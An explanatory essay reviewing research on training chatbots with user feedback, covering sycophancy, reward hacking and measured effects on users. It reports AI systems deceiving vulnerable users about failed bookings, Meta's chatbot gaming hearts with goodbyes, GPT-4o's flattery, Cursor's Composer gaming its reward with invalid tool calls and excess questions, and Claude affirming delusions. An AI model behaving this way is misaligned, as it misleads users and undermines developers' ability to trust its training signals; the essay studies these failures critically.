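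Filtering out harmful conversations failed in two ways. In the therapy and political tasks, the judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones left in. In the booking and advice tasks, the judge often didn't recognize the harm at all. With filtering, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of travelling more often. A traveller would eventually find out that a confirmation was false, but she might never learn that the assistant had talked her out of a trip because the website was down.

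The researchers acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice task unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a small minority of real people rate replies this way. That is a fair defence of the therapy result, the only one they tested with a small minority. They also trained on conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two. But the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence about what better methods would produce.

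### Hearts from real users

Meta soon published evidence from a live product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot partly on the heart that users can attach to a message. They built a model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and added its prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety. Mixing rewards is itself a remedy, since the other rewards are supposed to limit the influence of the users' signal. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

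| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the trained chatbot said goodbye more often, and at the highest weight it sometimes did so in reply after reply to a user who had typed gibberish. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Like manipulation, it comes from the gap between what people like and what the reward measures, but it isn't manipulation because nobody was deceived or pressured.

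Other findings are closer to manipulation. The chatbot became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it gave some proper refusals low scores because users dislike them. Both versions trained on hearts also did somewhat worse on safety.

Han and colleagues found the lower weight a reasonable compromise, though its gain in hearts could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. They suggest that later work count hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. This seems better than adjusting weights, because in a weighted mixture a big enough gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. This rule still depends on the helpfulness score, which comes from paid annotators who may also prefer a confident and friendly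 answer.

Meta's figures also matter for the 2 percent result, because only about one message in a thousand received a heart, whereas the simulated users rated every conversation. If the vulnerable 2 percent left hearts at the average rate, a million messages would yield only about 20 hearts from them, which is little to learn from. A company with hundreds of millions of users would collect far more. Meta broke its results down by kind of conversation but not by kind of user, so its results would not show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

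### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is a larger case. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, changed how the model used memory and introduced fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the effect.

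Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Both generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their impression. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users seemed to like it, and has since called this the wrong decision.

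Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful of them on users. The winning version, known internally as HH, gave answers that users preferred and made them more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise people.

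This closely resembles the selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. Even if OpenAI had kept thumbs ratings out of training, it could still have picked the most flattering candidate model by comparing how often users returned each day. So removing user signals from the reward is only a partial remedy if developers still use those signals to choose which model to release.

Users also provided the correction. Within two days, the most vocal users were publicly complaining that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and one got it to say that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. These complaints contained information that the ratings lacked, because people may rate a single pleasant reply highly but find the praise absurd after seeing a hundred such replies and comparing them with other people's.

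### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI withdrew HH, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it went back to a March version called GG, which was also sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, and later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good, and announce even subtle updates.

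The tests seem to have helped. OpenAI says GPT-5, released in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). That is the company's own measurement, but outside researchers have also found improvements. A study from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

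OpenAI has also announced small changes, including the 2026 update that made GPT-6 less flattering for some users, which suggests that the problem had persisted. The promise to block launches is harder to check, because the public may never hear of a model a company decides not to release.

The promise about long-term satisfaction looks weakest. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by year-end. In December, chief executive Sam Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. He reportedly thought the company had dealt with the method's worst effects and could now benefit from the increase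 in use that came with it.

Longer-term measures correct some mistakes, such as rewarding clickbait that people regret the next morning. But daily return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH scored highest on it. Meta likewise chose hearts partly because people who left more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in its second week. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot returns every day and may say they are satisfied. A better measure would cover what happens outside the conversation, such as whether the cook's restaurant stayed open, but companies rarely have this information, and collecting it would intrude on people's lives.

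GPT-4o's retirement shows how hard it is to rely on users' approval after a model has had time to affect them. OpenAI tried to replace it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The company withdrew the model on February 13, 2026, citing low traffic. In internal meetings, officials also said they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. One man quoted there says the model talked him out of suicide, and his testimony should count for something. But protests from people who had spent months with GPT-4o, like the soothed Alice's contentment, are weak evidence that it served them well.

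### Retraining a coding assistant every five hours

Users' reactions can also correct developers' mistakes. For example, the code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, but too many bad suggestions are distracting. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they used acceptances and rejections to teach the model when not to suggest anything.

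In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. A suggestion therefore scores better than silence on average only if the programmer has more than a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The retrained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total as before, with fewer interruptions.

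Cursor now trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects user interactions with the current model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and responses arrived 10.3 percent sooner.

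They argue for using real reactions because engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. Han and colleagues make a similar point about paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Both arguments are good, because a developer who ignored users' reactions would have only its own idea of what they need, and the way Tab used to interrupt people shows that this idea can be wrong.

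Composer also learned to game its reward. To read a file or run a command, it must issue a correctly formed instruction called a tool call. Cursor originally threw out examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Asking is often right, and a programmer might have found each question considerate. But the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They do not explain how they found the broken tool calls.

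Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, so every reward hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is more convincing for code than for conversation. A programmer can run the code, and code that stays in the project has usually survived some checking. The traveller with the failed booking could not check anything before she rated the reply, and a man encouraged by a chatbot to go back to a drug may not report a problem. The argument also assumes that what users want stays fixed while the system trains on it.

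Even in programming, these signals become less dependable if people stop checking the work. Cursor expects its models to work for hours in the background and get feedback on the finished result. That feedback may be a clearer signal if programmers inspect the result, but a worse one if they only glance at it. The company is also exploring versions adapted to particular organizations, which could help a team with unusual conventions. But fitting a model to a group's reactions also led the simulated therapy chatbot to treat vulnerable users differently.

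### Keeping users' ratings out of training

If user ratings are so easy to game, a developer could use paid annotators or automated judges instead. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

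Recent work also suggests that much sycophancy arises before models are trained on people's preferences, when they learn to imitate example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three open models with published versions from each stage of training. On all three benchmarks, the models were at least 92 percent as sycophantic after learning from examples as they were after preference training. On a test of social flattery, for example, OLMo 3 rose from 52.9 percent to 83.9 percent while learning from examples, then to 87.9 percent after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

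Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do, which seems right for the models they studied. But those models went through a fixed series of training stages once and were not repeatedly retrained on live ratings. GPT-4o's April update shows that later training can make a model noticeably more sycophantic, even if it was already somewhat sycophantic.

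Preferences also vary between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human ratings and found only a weak overall preference for answers that agreed with the user, which was often strongest where the user was right. The collections differed sharply, however, on false claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, it lost slightly more often than it won. Recruiting a broader group of raters, and checking that the data reward correction where it is needed, may therefore help more than banning ratings.

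An automated judge can introduce the same bias without any users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge model score answers by written rules that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained on the rules that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on the rules that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it, so the figure shows a possible effect, not necessarily a typical one.

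Rewarding a behaviour in one setting can also change how a system behaves in others. OpenAI offered a "nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and rewarded answers that suited it. The reward happened to favour mentions of goblins, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). The nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI started to trace it after a safety researcher suggested adding "goblin" and "gremlin" to a study of the chatbot's verbal habits. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but a habit of agreeing too readily is much harder to search for because no single word identifies it.

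Experiments on open models in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggest that suppressing sycophancy can also make a model worse at accepting valid corrections. A chatbot trained to resist the cook may also reject his correction when it has the wrong street.

A developer that solved all of this in training could still bring the problem back through memory. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user right before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often on average, without being retrained. Earlier conversation that revealed a person's character and views had a similar effect, even when that person was not the user.

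## How much do these systems change the people who use them?

Simulated users change their minds according to a programmer's rules, but real users have friends, jobs and other sources of news, and they may ignore what a feed or chatbot shows them. To measure a system's influence, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it or used a different version. The most reliable way to do this is to assign people to the groups at random. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause.

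Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by how widely individuals vary. Psychologists call a d of 0.2 small. At that size, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups were the same.

### Turning a feed on and turning it off

Social media feeds have the longest record of such tests. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, turned off for some users the algorithm that ranks posts. Turning it off on Facebook had no measurable effect on political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* This seemed to count against the popular view that ranked feeds were dividing Americans politically.

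For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. They altered its recommendations to create "filter bubbles", where people see mostly what they already agree with, and "rabbit holes", where each video leads to a more extreme one. The altered recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes.

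The University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* gives good evidence that one evening's recommendations have little effect on a person's politics. But it explains that participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the experiments could not detect a change that takes months to build up.

A longer experiment, on the social network X, did find a change. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment lasted about seven weeks and included 4,965 people, according to Nature Asia. Participants answered surveys before and after, and a browser extension recorded what their feeds contained.

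Users who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative on some current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Their opinions on the war in Ukraine also shifted, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The researchers detected no effect on which party people said they belonged to.

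Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of this asymmetry to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative posts and demoted those from traditional news media, and users responded by following conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. A chronological feed built from the accounts a person follows will still show those activists' posts, so switching off the algorithm doesn't restore the person's earlier feed.

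This gives a second way to read the Facebook result. Someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years may have made friends, joined groups and formed opinions partly under its influence. Turning off the ranking for an election campaign tests whether that influence wears off quickly, not whether it ever occurred. The chronological group therefore cannot show what users would have been like if they had never had a ranked feed.

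The X experiment doesn't prove that the same thing happened on Facebook, where the algorithm, the users and the year were all different. Facebook's ranking may simply have favoured neither party. The asymmetry on X may also come from differences between the users themselves. Gauthier and colleagues ran two parallel experiments on people who had been using different feeds, and those starting feeds were not randomly assigned. People who preferred a chronological feed may have been easier to influence for reasons unrelated to their lack of exposure. But the follows are recorded actions rather than survey answers, and they supply a plausible mechanism.

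The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than deeper political identities such as party loyalty, which may take much longer than a several-week experiment to shift. That is possible, but the same result would appear if party loyalty never shifted.

### Five days of advice from a chatbot that knows its user

A feed influences people mainly by choosing what they see. A chatbot also answers them, and many researchers expected personalised answers to influence people strongly. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the first controlled trials to follow such effects over several days, and most of the expected differences did not appear.

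In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. For about a third of the participants, the chatbot had no record of earlier conversations. For another third, it received summaries of them. For the rest, it received a description of the person that another model had written from a long questionnaire about their life, habits and personality.

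Participants rated both personalised versions of the chatbot as knowing them much better than the plain one did (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the questionnaire). But how close they felt to the chatbot was nearly the same in each case, averaging 4.18 over the five days with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither. Personalisation also didn't measurably change how competent, useful or creepy the chatbot seemed, how much people regretted what they had told it, or how capable they felt of managing their own lives.

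Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. After the last conversation, participants had to list unusual uses for a household object and believed that part of their bonus depended on the uses being plausible. The chatbot suggested some impossible uses. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of these suggestions than the other participants did.

In all three groups, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day (d = 0.19), and ratings of competence and usefulness rose almost as fast. By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people in general to seek care or friendship from chatbots, and especially to tell them intimate things. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalisation did.

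This conclusion is reasonable as a comparison between personalised and non-personalised chatbots, but less secure as a claim about the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. Participants were randomly assigned to have a personalised chatbot or not, but all of them had five days of conversation. Without a group that answered the same questions without talking to a chatbot, it is hard to separate the effect of the conversations from that of getting used to the study. Being paid to ask a chatbot about one's relationships for five days may itself make doing so seem more normal.

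Memory seemed to increase how much people disclosed without their noticing. People in the memory group described their conversations as no more intimate than the other groups did, but in their transcripts, personal disclosures per conversation rose by about 0.25 a day, compared with 0.16 in the plain group. The average over the whole week was also higher with memory, at 3.34 disclosures against 3.04, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. These counts were exploratory and need repeating before anyone relies on them.

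After the first conversation, personalisation had made people in both personalised groups less willing to follow the chatbot's advice (d = −0.35 and −0.41). The memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so knowledge of the user can't explain its effect. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the instructions on how to personalise, which both versions had from the start. The gap then narrowed, mostly in the questionnaire group.

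The least expected result was that participants in the plain and memory groups became less comfortable over the week about asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had read their questionnaire did not show the same fall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot given a file of facts feels more like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a friend and so competes with friends. This doesn't explain the result for the plain chatbot, which recalled nothing and was followed by the same fall.

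### Three weeks of agreement

A chatbot's habit of agreeing may matter more than what it knows about a person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) tested this by changing only how GPT-4o responded to people's views. One version had instructions to affirm what users thought. A second was neutral, with a further step that removed any leftover praise, and a third challenged users and pointed out flaws in their reasoning.

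In the longest of the five studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these three versions or to a group with no chatbot. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

Only one of the study's four main outcomes, all named in advance, differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, in intellectual humility, or in how they rated themselves compared with the average person.

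Satisfaction with real social life, a secondary measure, was slightly lower in the sycophantic group, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20), though this group spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot changed the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by those in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group this lead was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller lead to the lower satisfaction. Because only the chatbot was randomly assigned, the analysis can show that these results fit the expected pattern but not that the change in feeling understood came before the drop in satisfaction.

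A shorter study by the same team suggests how this might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people said what they expected from discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). In another study, of 1,099 people, however, users of the sycophantic version did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or see that person's side less, than users of the neutral version.

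These effects are small, and the report's title slightly overstates them by referring to change "over time". The greater inclination to ask the chatbot appeared early in the three weeks and then stayed about the same, so nothing indicates that it would triple after nine weeks. The comparison also exaggerates what a typical user would notice, because few people use a chatbot with all encouragement removed. However, the effects weren't limited to people with few friends.

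Letting people choose would not remove the problem either. In the last study, 500 people talked briefly to all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the rest to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Four weeks with a warmer machine

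Besides agreeing with users, a chatbot can please them by joking, claiming to have feelings and saying that it looks forward to the next conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind of warmth in which 2,028 British adults talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, most of them through general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

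The researchers adjusted the warmth of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's replies towards a certain trait when added to its internal calculations. Adding the full vector made the model as warm as possible, subtracting it made the model cold and formal, and fractions of it gave settings in between. Users couldn't talk the model out of its setting, though they can sometimes talk a model out of written instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that either did or didn't remember earlier chats.

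The trial draws on the psychological idea that how much people like something and how much they want it can change separately. A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them. At the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, as people tired of the warm models and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

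The results for attachment were different. People with warm models reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, by 5.8 points compared with the cold groups. Among another 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no difference to this interest a month later. So repeated use seems to have created some of the demand for more use, which is, in the terms used earlier, a preference change that favours the product that caused it.

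Because people may not report their own attachment accurately, Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high as among people who had had a single conversation, which suggests more than ordinary politeness. But the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence that a month of use creates some attachment than that warmth does.

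The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking for the model and their sadness at parting from it had risen or fallen. Twenty-three percent liked it less but were sadder to part from it, which the researchers treat as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that giving people a warm model instead of a cold one would produce this pattern in one more person out of every 23, or about four in 100, so most of those who showed it would probably have done so anyway. Some will have shown it only because their answers varied from week to week. The difference between the groups is harder to explain this way, since random variation should affect both alike. The difference was larger for people who had a warm model and also discussed personal matters, at one more in every 11.

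None of this measurably improved or damaged people's mental health. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a likely range of −0.05 to 0.05. On loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, which was also not significant. This null result is far more informative than one from a few minutes of video, because the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank as the weeks passed.

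People who talked with a chatbot about personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to help people rather than harmed them, because people who had them for a month ended up about as well as those who had only one conversation, while those who discussed politics ended up better. They are rightly cautious about this explanation, because people weren't randomly assigned to the one-conversation study.

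Warmth had its clearest effects on beliefs about AI. People who used warm models were 14.5 points closer to seeing theirs as a friend instead of a tool, though on average they still saw it as a tool. They were also 11 points more likely to feel that AI seems conscious and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that it is conscious. The effect on belief in AI consciousness did not appear after a single conversation.

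Warmth had the most effect at half the full vector, and people found the maximum off-putting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at 0.28, closer to the peak than to the cold end. Memory again had little effect, even though people noticed it. In two large trials, then, remembering a user mattered less than many had feared, at least over a few weeks and with the simple summaries that researchers have tried.

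The trials had conflicting results on whether people feel better understood over time. The feeling declined by 1.7 points a week with Kirk's models but rose slightly in Ibrahim's sycophantic and neutral groups. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference. It is too early to say whether chatbots keep or lose their ability to make people feel understood.

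### More confidence, no more truth

Opinions about friends and feelings can't be checked against a known answer, so it is hard to say whether a change in them is a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a problem that has a known answer. They gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. Most people think of something like "even numbers going up by two", but the actual rule was just "even numbers".

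Their theory is that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person, without flattery and without false statements. It only has to choose true examples that fit what the person already thinks. Suppose 100 people have seen 2, 4, 6, and each gives a 70 percent chance to "going up by two" and a 30 percent chance to "any even numbers". Seventy of them tell the chatbot the first rule and 30 the second. Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers happens to go up by two. (These figures are invented.)

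A sycophantic chatbot gives the 70 people a set that goes up by two, such as 8, 10, 12. They assume that it picked the set without regard to their guess. They would always see such a set if their rule were right, but only a tenth of the time if the other rule were right. So they raise their estimate that their rule is right from 70 percent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 96 percent. Of the 30 who guessed correctly, 27 get a set that rules out "going up by two", while three get one that fits it and also become 96 percent sure of the wrong rule.

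Now 73 people are 96 percent sure of the wrong rule and 27 have dropped it. The average belief in it is still 70 percent (0.73 × 0.96), so the group has learned nothing, though most of its members feel that they have. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general for people who reason this way. If the chatbot had ignored their guesses and picked even numbers at random, about 90 of the 100 would have seen a set that contradicted the wrong rule.

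In the experiment, 557 people went through three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, they stated a rule and rated how sure they were of it on a 100-point scale. The chatbot's method of choosing examples was randomly assigned.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
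| To fit the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot, which was not told to please anyone, had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version, told to make people feel clever and correct, did no worse than the ordinary one at helping them find the rule (11.8 percent found it). A pleasant tone may therefore be less of a problem than a one-sided choice of examples, which is also harder for users to spot.

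The result for confidence is strong, with a d of 1.04 between confirming and contradicting examples. The result for discovery is weaker, because the difference between those two groups (8.4 against 14.1 percent) could be due to chance, and the striking comparison with random numbers was exploratory. More people in the random group also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1 percent, against 1.8 percent in the confirming group). Even in that group, seven in ten people never found the right rule and learned only that they had been wrong. The exercise took about five minutes and concerned a rule that nobody cared about, so whether a cook's belief in his restaurant behaves the same way remains to be tested.

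### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Experiments like these show average effects on volunteers. They are poorly suited to studying rare and serious harms, because researchers can't ethically try to cause them and would seldom see them by accident. Researchers have to look for those harms in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

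They looked for disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which a person's beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation can contribute to any of these.

| Kind of distortion | What happens in the conversation | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude supports unfounded beliefs | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
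| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements to Claude | She trusts only its view of right and wrong | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that involve her values | Claude decides for her in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Claude models screened and rated the conversations, and no person read them. A small model first removed those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. It mostly rated the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does afterwards. It also looked for signs of an actual effect in users' remarks, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude had written.

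Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared more than once in 10,000 conversations. At a rate of 0.076 percent, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion potential daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those on software, which accounts for about 40 percent of Claude's use.

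The false beliefs usually started with the user rather than with Claude. A user would bring a suspicion, for instance that colleagues were spying on him, Claude would emphatically agree, and he would return with a larger suspicion. Some users went on to end relationships or confront the people they suspected. In cases involving actions rather than beliefs, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent its words unchanged. Some regretted it immediately, and a typical complaint was "it wasn't me".

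In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, and these were often the users who said they regretted it. Users thus seem to rate a harmful conversation poorly when they have recognised the harm, which someone with a new false belief has not. This matters because developers can use such ratings as rewards in training. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict people's preferences and found that it neither favoured nor discouraged potentially distorting replies much.

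The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer being misled. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. The ratings may also reflect special gratitude for help with personal crises, which is where these patterns occur. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic they checked, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

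The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers don't claim to know why. Two new Claude models had come out shortly before June, but the increase was gradual, and vulnerable people may have begun to use Claude more, confide in it more or rate it more often.

The categories themselves are also open to a reasonable objection. Suppose a woman describes how her partner treats her and asks whether it is abuse. If Claude says yes, the classifier may count this as a potential distortion of her values, though the answer may be correct and the first honest one she has had. Sharma and colleagues grant that deferring to someone isn't bad in itself, and that safety comes first in an emergency. But their method relies only on her side of the story, so it can't determine whether Claude helped her see her situation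 clearly or turned her against a decent man.

The method also can't follow a person from one conversation to the next, so it misses slow changes and regrets that come a month later. The researchers think their figures for actual effects are probably too low for this reason. The figures for severe potential could be too high or too low. Claude's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but one step is the difference between moderate and severe. Even a good classifier can overcount rare events. If 500 conversations in a million were severe, and the classifier found them all but also wrongly flagged one in 4,000 of the rest, it would report about 750, a third of them false.

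Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, so the developer was studying its own product and using its own models as judges. A Claude model might overlook faults it shares with the Claude model it is judging. The findings are unflattering to the company, which is some reason to trust them. The team also published its instructions to the classifier so that others can apply them to other chatbots, but outsiders still can't check the numbers because they don't have the conversations.

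### Which changes are well established?

The best-supported changes are those that researchers observed directly in people randomly assigned to a system. In one such experiment, X's algorithm led people to follow more activist accounts within seven weeks, and they kept following them after it was turned off. In another, one-sided examples made people more confident in a wrong rule within minutes, and the researchers could compare that confidence with the right answer.

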